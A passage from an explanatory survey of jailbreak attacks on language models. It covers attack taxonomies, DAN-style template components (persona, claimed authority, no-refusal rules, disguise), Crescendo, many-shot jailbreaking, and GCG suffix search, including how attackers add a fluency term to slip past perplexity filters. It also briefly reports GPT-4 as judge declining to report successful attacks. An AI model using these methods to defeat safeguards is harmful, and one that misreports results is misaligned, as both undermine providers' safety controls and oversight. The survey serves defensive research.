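- Shuffle-based attacks make small changes to the surface of the text, such as reordering it.
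- LLM-based attacks use another language model to write and refine the prompt.
- Multi-round attacks lead the model towards the forbidden content over several turns.
- Flaw-based attacks exploit a particular weakness, such as poor safety training in some languages.
- Strategy-based attacks rely on a manipulative approach that a person designed.
- Template-based attacks start with complete prompts and generate many variants of them.

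Xu and colleagues intend each type to have a distinct mechanism, and they classify an attack that fits several types under the dominant one. But the types describe different aspects of an attack. "Logprob-based" describes the feedback that guides the search, "LLM-based" describes what writes the prompt, and "multi-round" describes how the attack reaches the model. If a language model wrote a multi-turn attack based on a human strategy, the attack would fit three types. The names can also mislead. Xu and colleagues classify the DAN role-play as strategy-based, and the only template-based attack among the 34 in their table is GPTFuzzer, a program that mutates existing prompts.

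Their table is more useful than the seven types because it records in separate columns what access the attacker has to the model, whether the attack works on single tokens or whole prompts, whether it needs repeated feedback from the target, and how varied its prompts are. Most of the attacks need only black-box access.

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) propose sorting jailbreak prompts into 14 classes of cyberattack, such as malware, phishing and privilege escalation, so that security teams can relate them to threats they already know. They combined 125 harmful requests with 912 jailbreaking strategies to get about 114,000 prompts. Six language models voted on the class of each original request, and all 912 prompts built from that request received the same label. The labels therefore describe the harmful request and give no information about the jailbreaking strategy. They can still help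 a provider learn what sort of crime an attack would assist, but a request for racist jokes does not clearly fit any class of cyberattack.

Combining these vocabularies is confusing because the same term can have different meanings. Hossain and colleagues use "privilege escalation" for a task the attacker wants help with, gaining extra rights on somebody's computer, while Giarrusso and colleagues use it for a style of wording in which the attacker pretends to have special rights over the model.

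### Which attacks do the public tests cover?

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks classify attacks separately by target and technique, and use the classification to check what public benchmarks test. They took 932 papers from a database of research on attacks and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every attack on a model in use, leaving out attacks on training. This gave 6,366 mentions, which they reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging different names for the same attack. GCG alone had 29 names. They then arranged the attacks in a catalogue of 507 types. They added 106 of these types, which none of the papers mentioned, from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about threats.

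The researchers place each type of attack in a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets are safety bypass, system and tool hijacking, theft of information, and service disruption. They come from STRIDE, an established list of software threats. The researchers define each technique by the defence that would stop it. For instance, a model that always followed the ranking of its instructions would defeat "instructional" attacks, and one that could decode any disguise would defeat "obfuscation". The other techniques are persuasion, cross-modal attacks (through images or sound), indirect injection, and attacks on the model's internals.

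Safety bypass accounts for 377 of the 507 types, and service disruption for 27. Safety bypass fell from 92 per cent of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74 per cent in the first half of 2026. The benchmarks cover a narrower range of attacks than the research. HarmBench, a collection of jailbreak tests, covers four of the grid's 24 cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test indirect injection against agents, cover two more, for a total of at most six. Three other jailbreak benchmarks add none. None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption or attacks on the model's internals.

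The planted product review from the previous section, which made a shop's bot abuse its customers, is a safety bypass by indirect injection. The grid has no catalogued attack or benchmark for that combination. Iyer and colleagues explain the gap by noting that such an attack has to defeat two defences, since the model must first obey an outsider's text and then break its safety policy.

Some details of the audit are inconsistent. Iyer and colleagues claim that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but their own table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two. They also describe one of those cells, theft of information by indirect injection, as absent from the literature, although both benchmarks test it. Gemini's classifications were fairly accurate, with human reviewers accepting 92 per cent of a sample of 200. When Claude Opus 4.6 classified the same sample, it chose the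 same target 94.5 per cent of the time but the same cell only 80.5 per cent, so target seems to be the easier axis to apply consistently. The main finding doesn't depend on either model, because the researchers read the benchmarks' documentation themselves. The finding covers only public benchmarks, and companies may test more in private.

### One suffix in seven schemes

Suppose again that a provider forbids cake recipes. An attacker runs GCG on an open model and finds a suffix. They then add the suffix to a request for a sponge cake recipe, send it to a commercial chatbot, and get the recipe. Each scheme labels this attack differently.

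| Scheme | Label for the attack | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Misuse violation, by prompt injection | Target and delivery |
| OWASP | Prompt injection | Risk to the application |
| MITRE ATLAS | Jailbreak | The attacker's technique |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Automatic attack, outside the seven families | Search method |
| Xu and colleagues | Logprob-based, white-box, token-level | Search method and access |
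| Iyer and colleagues | Safety bypass by obfuscation | Target and the defence it gets past |
| Hossain and colleagues | None for a cake recipe; "phishing" if the request were for a phishing email | Content requested |

Most of the disagreement arises because the labels describe different things. The search was "white-box" because it needed the open model's weights, but the attacker had only black-box access to the chatbot. Iyer and colleagues deal with this by counting GCG, the method, separately from the suffixes it produces. Giarrusso and colleagues' scheme is still ambiguous, because its obfuscation family includes short trigger phrases found by optimisation, yet they classified attacks that relied mainly on such triggers as "automatic attacks".

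The car dealer's refund string came from the same search program as the suffix and looks much like it, and a customer could type either into a chat window. They differ only in target, since the refund string breaks the dealer's rule rather than the provider's. A scheme based on wording or search method would group them together, even though different people have to fix them.

### Choosing an axis

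Classifying attacks by target is the best way to decide who should act and how. The provider is responsible for the safety policy and can improve the training or add safeguard classifiers. The provider must also keep private material out of the training data. An operator can leave secrets out of the system prompt and require human approval for refunds. Whoever runs the model can cap the length of answers and the spending on each account.

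Wording matters more for detection, because a filter processes the text before anyone knows what the attacker has achieved. A filter built to catch one kind of wording may miss another. For example, a filter for strange strings will miss a fluent bedtime story. Delivery determines which text the filter has to check, since checking only the user's messages won't catch an instruction hidden in a web page.

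Search method and access help in estimating the resources an attacker needs. Geiping and colleagues ran GCG for 500 to 3,000 steps with 512 candidate strings at each step, or roughly 256,000 to 1.5 million candidates for one attack, and they needed the model's weights. Somebody who copies a role-play prompt from a forum needs only a chat window. Once a search has found a string, though, anyone else can paste it without repeating the search, as long as it still works.

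## What are jailbreak templates made of?

Most jailbreak templates combine a few recurring components. A typical one gives the model a character to play, tells it that the usual rules don't apply, forbids it to refuse, and sets the form of the answer. The table goes through the components, again with the example of a provider that forbids cake recipes.

| Component | What the attacker asks of the model | Cake version |
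|---|---|---|
| Persona or scene | To answer as a character, or inside a story | A baker in a play teaches an apprentice |
| Claim of authority | To treat the rules as lifted, because of who is asking or what "mode" the model is in | The user claims to be testing the recipe rules for the provider |
| Rule against refusing | To leave out refusals and warnings | The baker never turns down a question |
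| Prescribed opening or format | To begin with set words, or to answer as a list, a script or a program's output | The answer must be a numbered list |
| Disguise | To read the request, or write the answer, in another language or a code | The request is in Swahili |
| Payload slot | To apply all of this to whatever the attacker puts here | "How do I bake a sponge cake?" |

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng et al., 2023) distinguishes two ways of changing the setting. Some templates give the model a persona but still ask it to answer a question. Others also change the apparent task, for example by asking the model to finish a paragraph or guess a program's output, so that the result includes the forbidden content.

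Telling the model how to begin its answer makes a refusal less likely, because the first words strongly influence the rest. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of tricks like this to competing objectives in the model's training, and the success of disguised requests to safety training that doesn't cover all of the model's abilities.

Templates that follow the same pattern may use different components. Damianakis and Psounis mapped Liu and colleagues' ten patterns onto smaller components and found that the "research experiment" pattern could be either a stated research purpose or a story set in a laboratory.

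### DAN

The best-known template is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which circulated in many versions from the winter of 2022–23. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the earliest copy in their collection to a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023.

In a typical version, the user tells ChatGPT to play a second AI called DAN, which has escaped OpenAI's rules. The prompt lists things that DAN can supposedly do and ChatGPT can't, such as looking things up online, and tells the model to invent information if it has none. The user promises to point out when the model breaks character. DAN also starts with ten points and loses five for each refusal. No software keeps the score, so the penalty is only more text for the model to continue.

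Liu and colleagues tried four versions of DAN on 40 questions, five times per question. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of its 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. Ten of the questions were about political campaigning and government decisions, which ChatGPT answered even without a jailbreak. Excluding those 50 attempts widens the gap, since DAN 5.0 succeeded in only 43 of the other 150. Liu and colleagues think that OpenAI had learned to block the older versions, though the newer ones may also have been better written.

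A later family of templates, which Shen and colleagues call "Advanced", added more components to the persona. These prompts told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, claimed it was running in developer mode, and required an answer to every question. They averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for DAN and its close variants. The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023.

### Four collections of prompts

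Besides the collections of Liu and Shen, *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gathered templates from forums and prompt-sharing sites, while *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) drew on logs of ordinary people's conversations with chatbots. Its researchers kept a prompt if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the exchange and the prompt also drew a harmful answer from a small model with light safety training.

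| Collection | Sample | How the researchers sorted it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 78 templates from the site Jailbreak Chat, to April 2023 | By hand, into 3 types and 10 patterns | 83% on GPT-3.5, 66% on GPT-4 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 shared prompts, December 2022 to December 2023 | By software, into 131 families with similar wording | 68.5% on each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
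| Yu and colleagues | 448 templates | By hand, into 5 categories and 10 patterns | 20% to 29%, depending on category, across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | About 16,850 prompts from chat logs | By GPT-4, into 5,688 tactics | No comparable test of the prompts as found |

The rates for Liu and colleagues come from their counts of successes and exclude the two categories that ChatGPT answered even without a jailbreak. Their text gives 87.2 per cent for GPT-4, but that is GPT-3.5's rate with those categories included. GPT-4's rate with them included is 74.6 per cent.

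The success rates vary so much partly because the researchers tested different selections of prompts. Shen and colleagues used five prompts from each of the 11 largest families, and a family probably grows large because its prompts work. Their questions were also fairly easy, since GPT-3.5 answered 41.0 per cent of them without a template. Yu and colleagues tested a more mixed collection and got much lower rates, even though they counted any response short of a refusal as a success. None of these figures measures the success rate of a typical jailbreak, and all the models tested are now old.

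The collections are more alike in what the templates contain, which is mostly some kind of pretending. Liu and colleagues found it in 97 per cent of their templates. Role-play made up 80 per cent of Yu and colleagues' collection, with 218 templates for simulating another AI and 141 for other role-play. Pretending is probably common partly because inventing a character takes no technical knowledge.

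People also combine many tactics in one prompt. The prompts in *WildTeaming at Scale* averaged 6.3 tactics each, including some that earlier lists had missed, such as opening with a content warning, blaming the model for not complying, or presenting the request as a joke. The researchers found 35 tactics by reading about 200 prompts, then had GPT-4 search the remaining prompts for these and new ones. It returned 105,438 instances, which software merged into the 5,688 tactics. The number of tactics depends heavily on how similar two descriptions must be to count as one, so it measures the variety of wording better than the number of distinct weaknesses.

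### Which components went with success?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Yu and colleagues, who changed one component of a strong template at a time and asked for misinformation with each version. The template has two fictional characters, one who asks questions and another, without morals, who answers them. It was one of four templates they had found that drew a response other than a refusal more than half the time, averaged over three models.

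They used two measures. People scored each response from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for a detailed answer. The jailbreak success rate is the share of responses that scored above 0. The expected maximum harmfulness (EMH) takes the highest score for each question and averages these over the questions:

EMH(p, Q) = (1/|Q|) · Σ_q max_i s_q,i

where p is the template, Q the set of questions, and s_q,i the score of the i-th response to question q.

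Deleting either the description of the amoral persona or the rule against refusing cut the success rate by almost half. Shortening those passages lowered it less, and the characters' names mattered little. Removing the demand for a detailed answer changed EMH more than the success rate, because the model still responded but its best answers were less detailed. These results come from one template and one kind of content, so they can't establish a general rule.

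Liu and colleagues' ranking of patterns is weaker evidence. Templates that simulate a jailbroken model had the highest success rate, 93.5 per cent, and those that embed the question in a program had the lowest, 69.0 per cent. But each of those patterns appeared in only two templates, judging by the numbers of attempts, so the ranking could easily reflect the quality of individual prompts. Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute the low rate for program templates to ChatGPT sometimes explaining the program and ignoring the question inside it.

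In Yu and colleagues' larger sample, templates that mixed several strategies did best, at 29 per cent, followed by simulated AIs at 27 per cent. Templates that only dictated the structure of the response did worst, at 20 per cent. The prescribed opening also made little difference in a test from *WildTeaming at Scale*. When the researchers stopped including it in every attack on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the success rate fell only from 95.1 to 92.7 per cent. However, Vicuna-7B was so easy to jailbreak that this test is weak evidence about the value of any component.

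Longer jailbreak prompts seem to succeed slightly more often. Jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. They found a correlation of 0.156 between length and success, which was not statistically significant, while Yu and colleagues found a significant correlation of 0.207. The two results are compatible, because Shen and colleagues' main test had only 55 prompts, too few to reliably detect a correlation that small. If the larger figure is right, length accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in success. Longer prompts may do better simply because they contain more components.

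### Translation and encoding

An attacker can disguise the request or the answer. They may translate a question that the model refuses in English, or ask in English for an answer in something like Pig Latin and decode it afterwards. A code works the same way if the model can read it, so a more capable model may be vulnerable to disguises that a weaker one couldn't understand.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, translated 745 forbidden questions from English into eight other languages, including Chinese and Swahili. They tested them on their own and inside seven templates. GPT-4 resisted the templates better than GPT-3.5, but it was not clearly better at refusing the bare questions. In the Llama family, newer and larger models did better on both.

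Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on data from the same set of questions, and the attack success rate fell by 96.2 per cent. This suggests that developers can fix this weakness in languages they train on. The result is weaker evidence about other languages or disguises, because the training and test examples came from the same source.

### How templates spread and stopped working

Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had shared jailbreaks, of which 632 had done so only once. Another 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, and the most prolific posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days.

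About nine in ten families of prompts had fewer than nine members. These lasted 42 days on average, while the larger families lasted 208 days. New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites about three weeks later, but from September 2023 websites such as FlowGPT supplied most of the new ones. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and its authors had asked people not to post the prompts publicly in case somebody noticed them.

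Shen and colleagues also measured the effect of updates by comparing dated versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had kept available. The average success rate of their main templates was 68.5 per cent on the March 2023 version, 67.1 per cent on June's and 10.3 per cent on November's. The rate for plain questions stayed at about 41 per cent, so OpenAI had apparently made the model better at resisting templates without making it stricter about topics. The November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the request was placed inside an old template. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against the templates themselves.

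That safeguard was fragile. The best remaining template worked 47.7 per cent of the time, but one with typing errors in a tenth of its words worked 85.7 per cent of the time. Three unmodified prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80 per cent of the time.

Training on a wide variety of attacks is more promising than recognising known wording. *WildTeaming at Scale* combined tactics from the chat logs into new attacks and fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on them. The attack success rate fell from 71.0 to 1.7 per cent on new attacks of the same kind, and from 66.0 to 14.0 per cent on DAN-style templates from another collection. The training data also had to include harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Without them, the model refused 54.4 per cent of such prompts, compared with 1.6 per cent after training on the full mixture.

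### From amateur authors to automatic ones

Yu and colleagues also asked 92 people to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5, with as many attempts as they liked. Half rated themselves as novices. Most novices began by asking directly, which never worked, but many went on to invent their own ways of disguising the request. Some claimed the story would protect somebody from danger, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. The self-described experts did better overall but tended to copy known templates. Half the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but their best results were not significantly better than those of people who worked alone.

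One participant went further and made ChatGPT the attacker, passing messages between it and the target. Yu and colleagues automated this idea as a loop:

1. An assistant model rewrites the prompt.
2. The target model responds.
3. A judge model scores the response for harm.
4. The assistant revises the prompt in light of the score.

The researchers gave the loop 766 prompts that had failed in the user study. Within 100 interactions per prompt, it turned 729 of them into prompts that produced fake news, mostly by rewording them. The 37 failures were short, plain requests with no fictional frame to build on. The test covered only one request and one model, so the 95 per cent conversion rate is weak evidence of how the loop would perform on harder targets.

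PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is a well-known version of the same loop. One language model writes a prompt, receives the target's response and a judge's score, and revises the prompt. PAIR needs only black-box access to the target. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) tries several revisions at each step and discards the unpromising branches. GPTFuzzer uses a language model to mutate human-written templates and keeps the successful variants for further mutation. Its name comes from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs.

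PAIR requires few queries. *WildTeaming at Scale* found that it needed between three and four queries per success on four open models, 6.7 on GPT-3.5 and 9.6 on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It eventually succeeded on 78.6 per cent of the requests to GPT-4. Rababah, Wu and colleagues note in *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* that PAIR performs poorly against models with strong safety fine-tuning, where people have to adjust its instructions by hand.

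Automatic attacks can also keep reusing one idea. The WildTeaming attack avoids this by choosing tactics at random from its catalogue each time. Its success rate at finding one working attack on GPT-4 was 79.9 per cent, about the same as PAIR's, but it was better at finding several different ones. Averaged over the tasks of finding one to five distinct attacks within 30 tries, it scored 60.1 per cent and PAIR 44.9 per cent. Finding different attacks matters more to defenders, who want to discover many weaknesses, than to an attacker who needs only one.

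### Crescendo and gradual escalation

Some jailbreaks spread the components over a conversation. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, in which the user starts with an innocent question and moves towards the forbidden content in small steps. Someone who wants the cake recipe might first ask about the history of baking, then pick a cake the model mentions and ask how people used to make it. No message has to contain the full forbidden request, because each builds on the model's previous answer.

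Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a bigger one. A more mechanical explanation is that the model tends to continue patterns in recent text, including its own. Crescendo's reliance on earlier text also makes it hard to detect with a filter that checks each user message separately.

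They tried it by hand on ten forbidden tasks, with up to four attempts per task, and succeeded on nearly all of them with systems that included ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. When a model refused, they usually edited the question and sent it again, which erased the refusal from the conversation. In two cases, Gemini's model produced the forbidden text, but an output filter then blocked it.

Yu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a month earlier. A participant in their study suggested escalating gradually, but when the researchers tried it, the model began refusing halfway through. Their test was brief, and they don't mention going back to edit a refused question, which may explain much of the difference.

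Russinovich and colleagues also automated Crescendo with a loop like PAIR's. On a standard set of harmful requests, they reported that it scored 29 to 61 per cent higher than PAIR and other methods on GPT-4, and 49 to 71 per cent higher on Gemini Pro. They needed a second judge to check the first, because GPT-4 sometimes identified an attack as successful but refused to report it as a success.

Defences built for single prompts may not work against attacks spread over a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a test of a model trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt its internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier work, a range of single-prompt attacks had an average success rate of 3.8 per cent against circuit breakers. In this test, automated Crescendo attacks, with up to ten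 turns and ten edited retries, succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because the automatic judge didn't always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand and confirmed that these worked.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

An attacker can also use many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long made-up dialogue in a single prompt, before the real request. In the dialogue, an assistant answers one forbidden question after another. For the cake recipe, it might consist of hundreds of exchanges about bread, biscuits and pies. Earlier researchers had tried the idea with a few examples. Longer versions became practical when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text that a model can process at once.

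Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law up to hundreds of examples. They measured how unlikely the model found a harmful answer, using the negative logarithm of its probability. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

−ln p(n) ≈ C · n^(−α)

where p(n) is the probability of the harmful answer after n examples, and C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. A higher C means that the harmful answer starts out less likely, and a higher α means that each added example helps the attacker more.

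Suppose, for illustration, that C is 40 and α is 0.5. With 4 examples, −ln p is 20, so the probability is about two in a billion. With 256 examples, −ln p is 2.5, and the probability is about 8 per cent. A test with only a few examples could therefore make a model look safe when a much longer prompt would succeed.

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and got Claude 2.0 to insult users and give instructions for building weapons. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, reports that models also follow this kind of power law when they learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt. This makes the attack hard to remove, because developers want models to keep the ability to learn from examples.

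According to Schaeffer, a co-author, fine-tuning only raised the number of examples the attacker needed. In the invented case above, if fine-tuning doubled C to 80 and left α unchanged, the attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach the same 8 per cent. Modifying the prompt worked better, and in one case it cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent.

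## How are special strings found, and do they still work?

The best-known searches for special strings change one token at a time and test which changes help. The resulting strings still jailbreak some open models when the attacker can run the search directly on those models. But strings found on a small open model rarely work on the large commercial models of 2025, and a simple filter catches most gibberish strings.

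### Universal triggers and AutoPrompt

The method is older than chatbots. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short sequences of tokens that push a model towards one chosen output, whatever text comes with them. They wanted the trigger t that solves

arg min_t E_x [L(ỹ, f(t; x))]

where x is an input from a dataset, f(t; x) is the model's output when the trigger comes before x, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and L is a loss that is small when the model gives that output. The trigger is universal because the search averages the loss over many inputs.

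Wallace and colleagues mostly targeted models that sort text into categories or pick out answers from a passage. One model classified whether a second sentence follows from a first. When they put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, the model output "contradiction" in 99.43 per cent of the cases where the original sentence did follow.

The closest they came to a jailbreak was a trigger for GPT-2, a text predictor that OpenAI released in 2019. They ran the search on a small version of GPT-2 and found a trigger of six nonsense tokens. Of 100 texts the model wrote after this trigger, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. A version three times the size produced such statements 58 per cent of the time. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the trigger also worked unchanged on OPT-350M, a model from a different developer. However,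 GPT-2 had no safety training, so the trigger did not have to overcome a refusal.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used a similar search for a harmless purpose, to find out what a model already knows. They turned tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions and searched for extra tokens that made the right word more probable. Their program used gradients to shortlist tokens, then ran the model on each to see which helped most. BERT, an early language model, classified 82.3 per cent of film reviews correctly with the prompts they found, compared with 63.2 per cent with a handwritten prompt.

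### The loss that GCG minimises

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of search to models with safety training. Its method, GCG, adds a suffix to the request and searches for the tokens that make the model most likely to begin by agreeing. For the forbidden cake recipe, the target opening might be "Sure, here is how to bake a sponge cake". The search targets only the opening because a model that has started to comply will usually continue.

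The target repeats the request because a search that aimed only for "Sure" might find a suffix instructing the model to forget the question and tell a joke. The model would then agree and tell the joke, so the suffix would have hijacked it without jailbreaking it.

Let x be the whole input, including the request and the suffix, and let y₁ to y_H be the tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability:

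L(x) = −ln p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the target has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, each given the tokens before it. The whole target has a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004, so the loss is −ln 0.004 = 5.52. The first token contributes 4.61 of this, because the model is much more likely to start with a refusal. Now suppose swapping one token of the suffix raises the first probability to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged. The target's probability rises to 0.08 and the loss falls to 2.53. The target is now 20 times as likely, but a refusal is probably still more likely, so the search continues.

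### Choosing a swap

Gradients normally guide a search by showing which way to adjust a number. A token can't be adjusted slightly, because the vocabulary has nothing between one token and the next. The program could instead test every possible single-token swap, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 20-token suffix, each step would require running the model about 640,000 times.

GCG uses the gradient to narrow the choice of replacement tokens. It represents each token of the suffix as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if any of these entries grew slightly. Swapping a token changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which is a much bigger change, so the estimate may be badly wrong. The gradient can therefore rank the candidates, but it can't reliably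 predict how any one swap will affect the loss.

In the published experiments, each step worked as follows:

1. For each of the 20 positions, the program shortlisted the 256 tokens with the most promising gradients.
2. It drew 512 single-token swaps at random from these shortlists.
3. It ran the model on all 512 resulting suffixes and computed their actual losses.
4. It kept the suffix with the lowest loss and began the next step.

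Here is how the third and fourth steps might go in the toy example, with only three candidates. The current loss is 5.52.

| Swap | Rank by gradient | Probabilities of the three target tokens | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.008, 0.5, 0.7 | 5.88 |
| B | 2 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 2.53 |
| C | 3 | 0.02, 0.5, 0.8 | 4.83 |

A program that trusted the ranking would choose A and make the suffix worse. GCG tests all three and keeps B.

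AutoPrompt also tests its candidates, but it picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there, while GCG tries swaps at many positions in the same step. This change made a big difference when Zou and colleagues tried to get a small Llama 2 chat model to output an exact harmful sentence. GCG succeeded 57 per cent of the time and AutoPrompt 3 per cent.

To find a universal suffix s, the program adds up the losses over several requests j and several models m:

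minimise Σₘ Σⱼ L_{m,j}(s)

For a fixed set of requests and models, this is the same as minimising the average. The program starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on those it already has. It also limits the size of each request's gradient so that no single request dominates the ranking. Models are easy to combine if they divide text into the same tokens, as the different versions of Vicuna do.

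### Results in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, their own collection of harmful sentences and requests. They counted a request as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry it out.

| Test | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful sentences, one string for each | 88% | 57% |
| Harmful requests, one suffix for each | 99% | 56% |
| One suffix made for 25 requests, tried on those 25 | 100% | 88% |
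| The same suffix, tried on 100 new requests | 98% | 84% |

On Llama 2, the shared suffix did better than suffixes made for individual requests. This could be luck, since each model had only one shared suffix. Searching over many requests may also keep the program from getting stuck on a string that is only slightly better than its neighbours.

For the transfer experiment, the researchers made two suffixes using Vicuna models and a third using both Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. They also joined the three into one long suffix, then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 requests.

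| Model | Plain request | Best short suffix | At least one of the four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People tend to quote the last column, but it gives the attacker up to four tries. The test was even more lenient for PaLM-2, because the researchers sampled eight answers each time and counted a success if any complied. Elsewhere in the paper, the rates are 87.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 per cent for GPT-4, and the difference from the table is not explained. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs.

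A longer search sometimes produced a suffix that worked less well on other models. In the run on four models, transfer improved for roughly the first half of the search and then got worse, although the loss was still falling slightly, apparently because the suffix was becoming specialised to the models in the search. Wallace and colleagues saw something similar in 2019, when deleting some tokens from a trigger raised its success rate on a different model from 49.7 to 72.9 per cent.

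### How reliable is transfer?

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search three times for each set of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, and tried the strings on 13 open models. They subtracted the success rate of the plain requests, so their figures show how much the strings added. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the strings added nothing on average. Strings also did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

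The models' safety training seemed to matter a lot. The Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models, which had learned from preferences between answers, were hard to jailbreak even when the search ran on them directly. On Llama 2 13B, direct search raised the success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points. Models that had only learned to imitate good answers were much more vulnerable, including one that looked safe without an added string because it gave harmful answers to just 2.1 per cent of plain requests, averaged over five tests.

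This result differs from the 84 per cent that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B partly because Meade and colleagues used a more varied set of requests and a stricter judge, but chance also plays a large part. Meade and colleagues made three strings on the two Llama 2 models together, and two of them got no harmful answers from either model. Powerful transferable strings exist, as the 2023 results show, but an attacker can't count on finding one in a given run.

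*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found similar variation on a much larger scale. Its researchers made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on at least 2 per cent of the requests, which is only about 15 but more than the one each was made for. The strongest suffixes worked by capturing the model's attention.

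### Detecting gibberish with perplexity

A GCG suffix usually looks like nonsense, which makes it easy to detect. A language model assigns low probabilities to the tokens of a nonsensical text, so a filter can use those probabilities to flag it. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text X with N tokens, it is

ppl(X) = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A string's perplexity is 10 if each token has a probability of one in 10, and 10,000 if each has a probability of one in 10,000.

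In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so the filter blocks prompts for strange wording, not for harmful topics. For each of five open models, at most 1 per cent of GCG prompts got past the filter.

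A second version of the filter checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens, because fluent text can hide a short string. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 40, but a window inside the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000.

Ordinary people also write strange text, so both filters raised false alarms. On average, the first filter flagged about 6 per cent of harmless instructions and the windowed one about 9 per cent. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to block outright and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

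An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

A larger α puts more weight on fluency. With α at 0.1, almost all of the strings passed the first filter, but only about 20 per cent passed the windowed one, and a larger α made the attack useless. Of the ten-token strings, 32 per cent passed the windowed filter. GCG changes one token at a time, which makes it hard to produce a string that is both fluent and effective. Jain and colleagues warned that better search methods might make this easier.

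Researchers soon designed searches that produce readable text. Two of them are called AutoDAN. One improves handwritten jailbreak templates with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful prompts. The other uses gradients but writes the string from left to right, choosing each token both for its effect on the target and for how naturally it follows the preceding text. Perplexity filters are much less effective against either because the results resemble ordinary prose. AdvPrompter, PAIR and TAP produce readable text more simply, by having a language model write it.

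### Text that imitates turn markers

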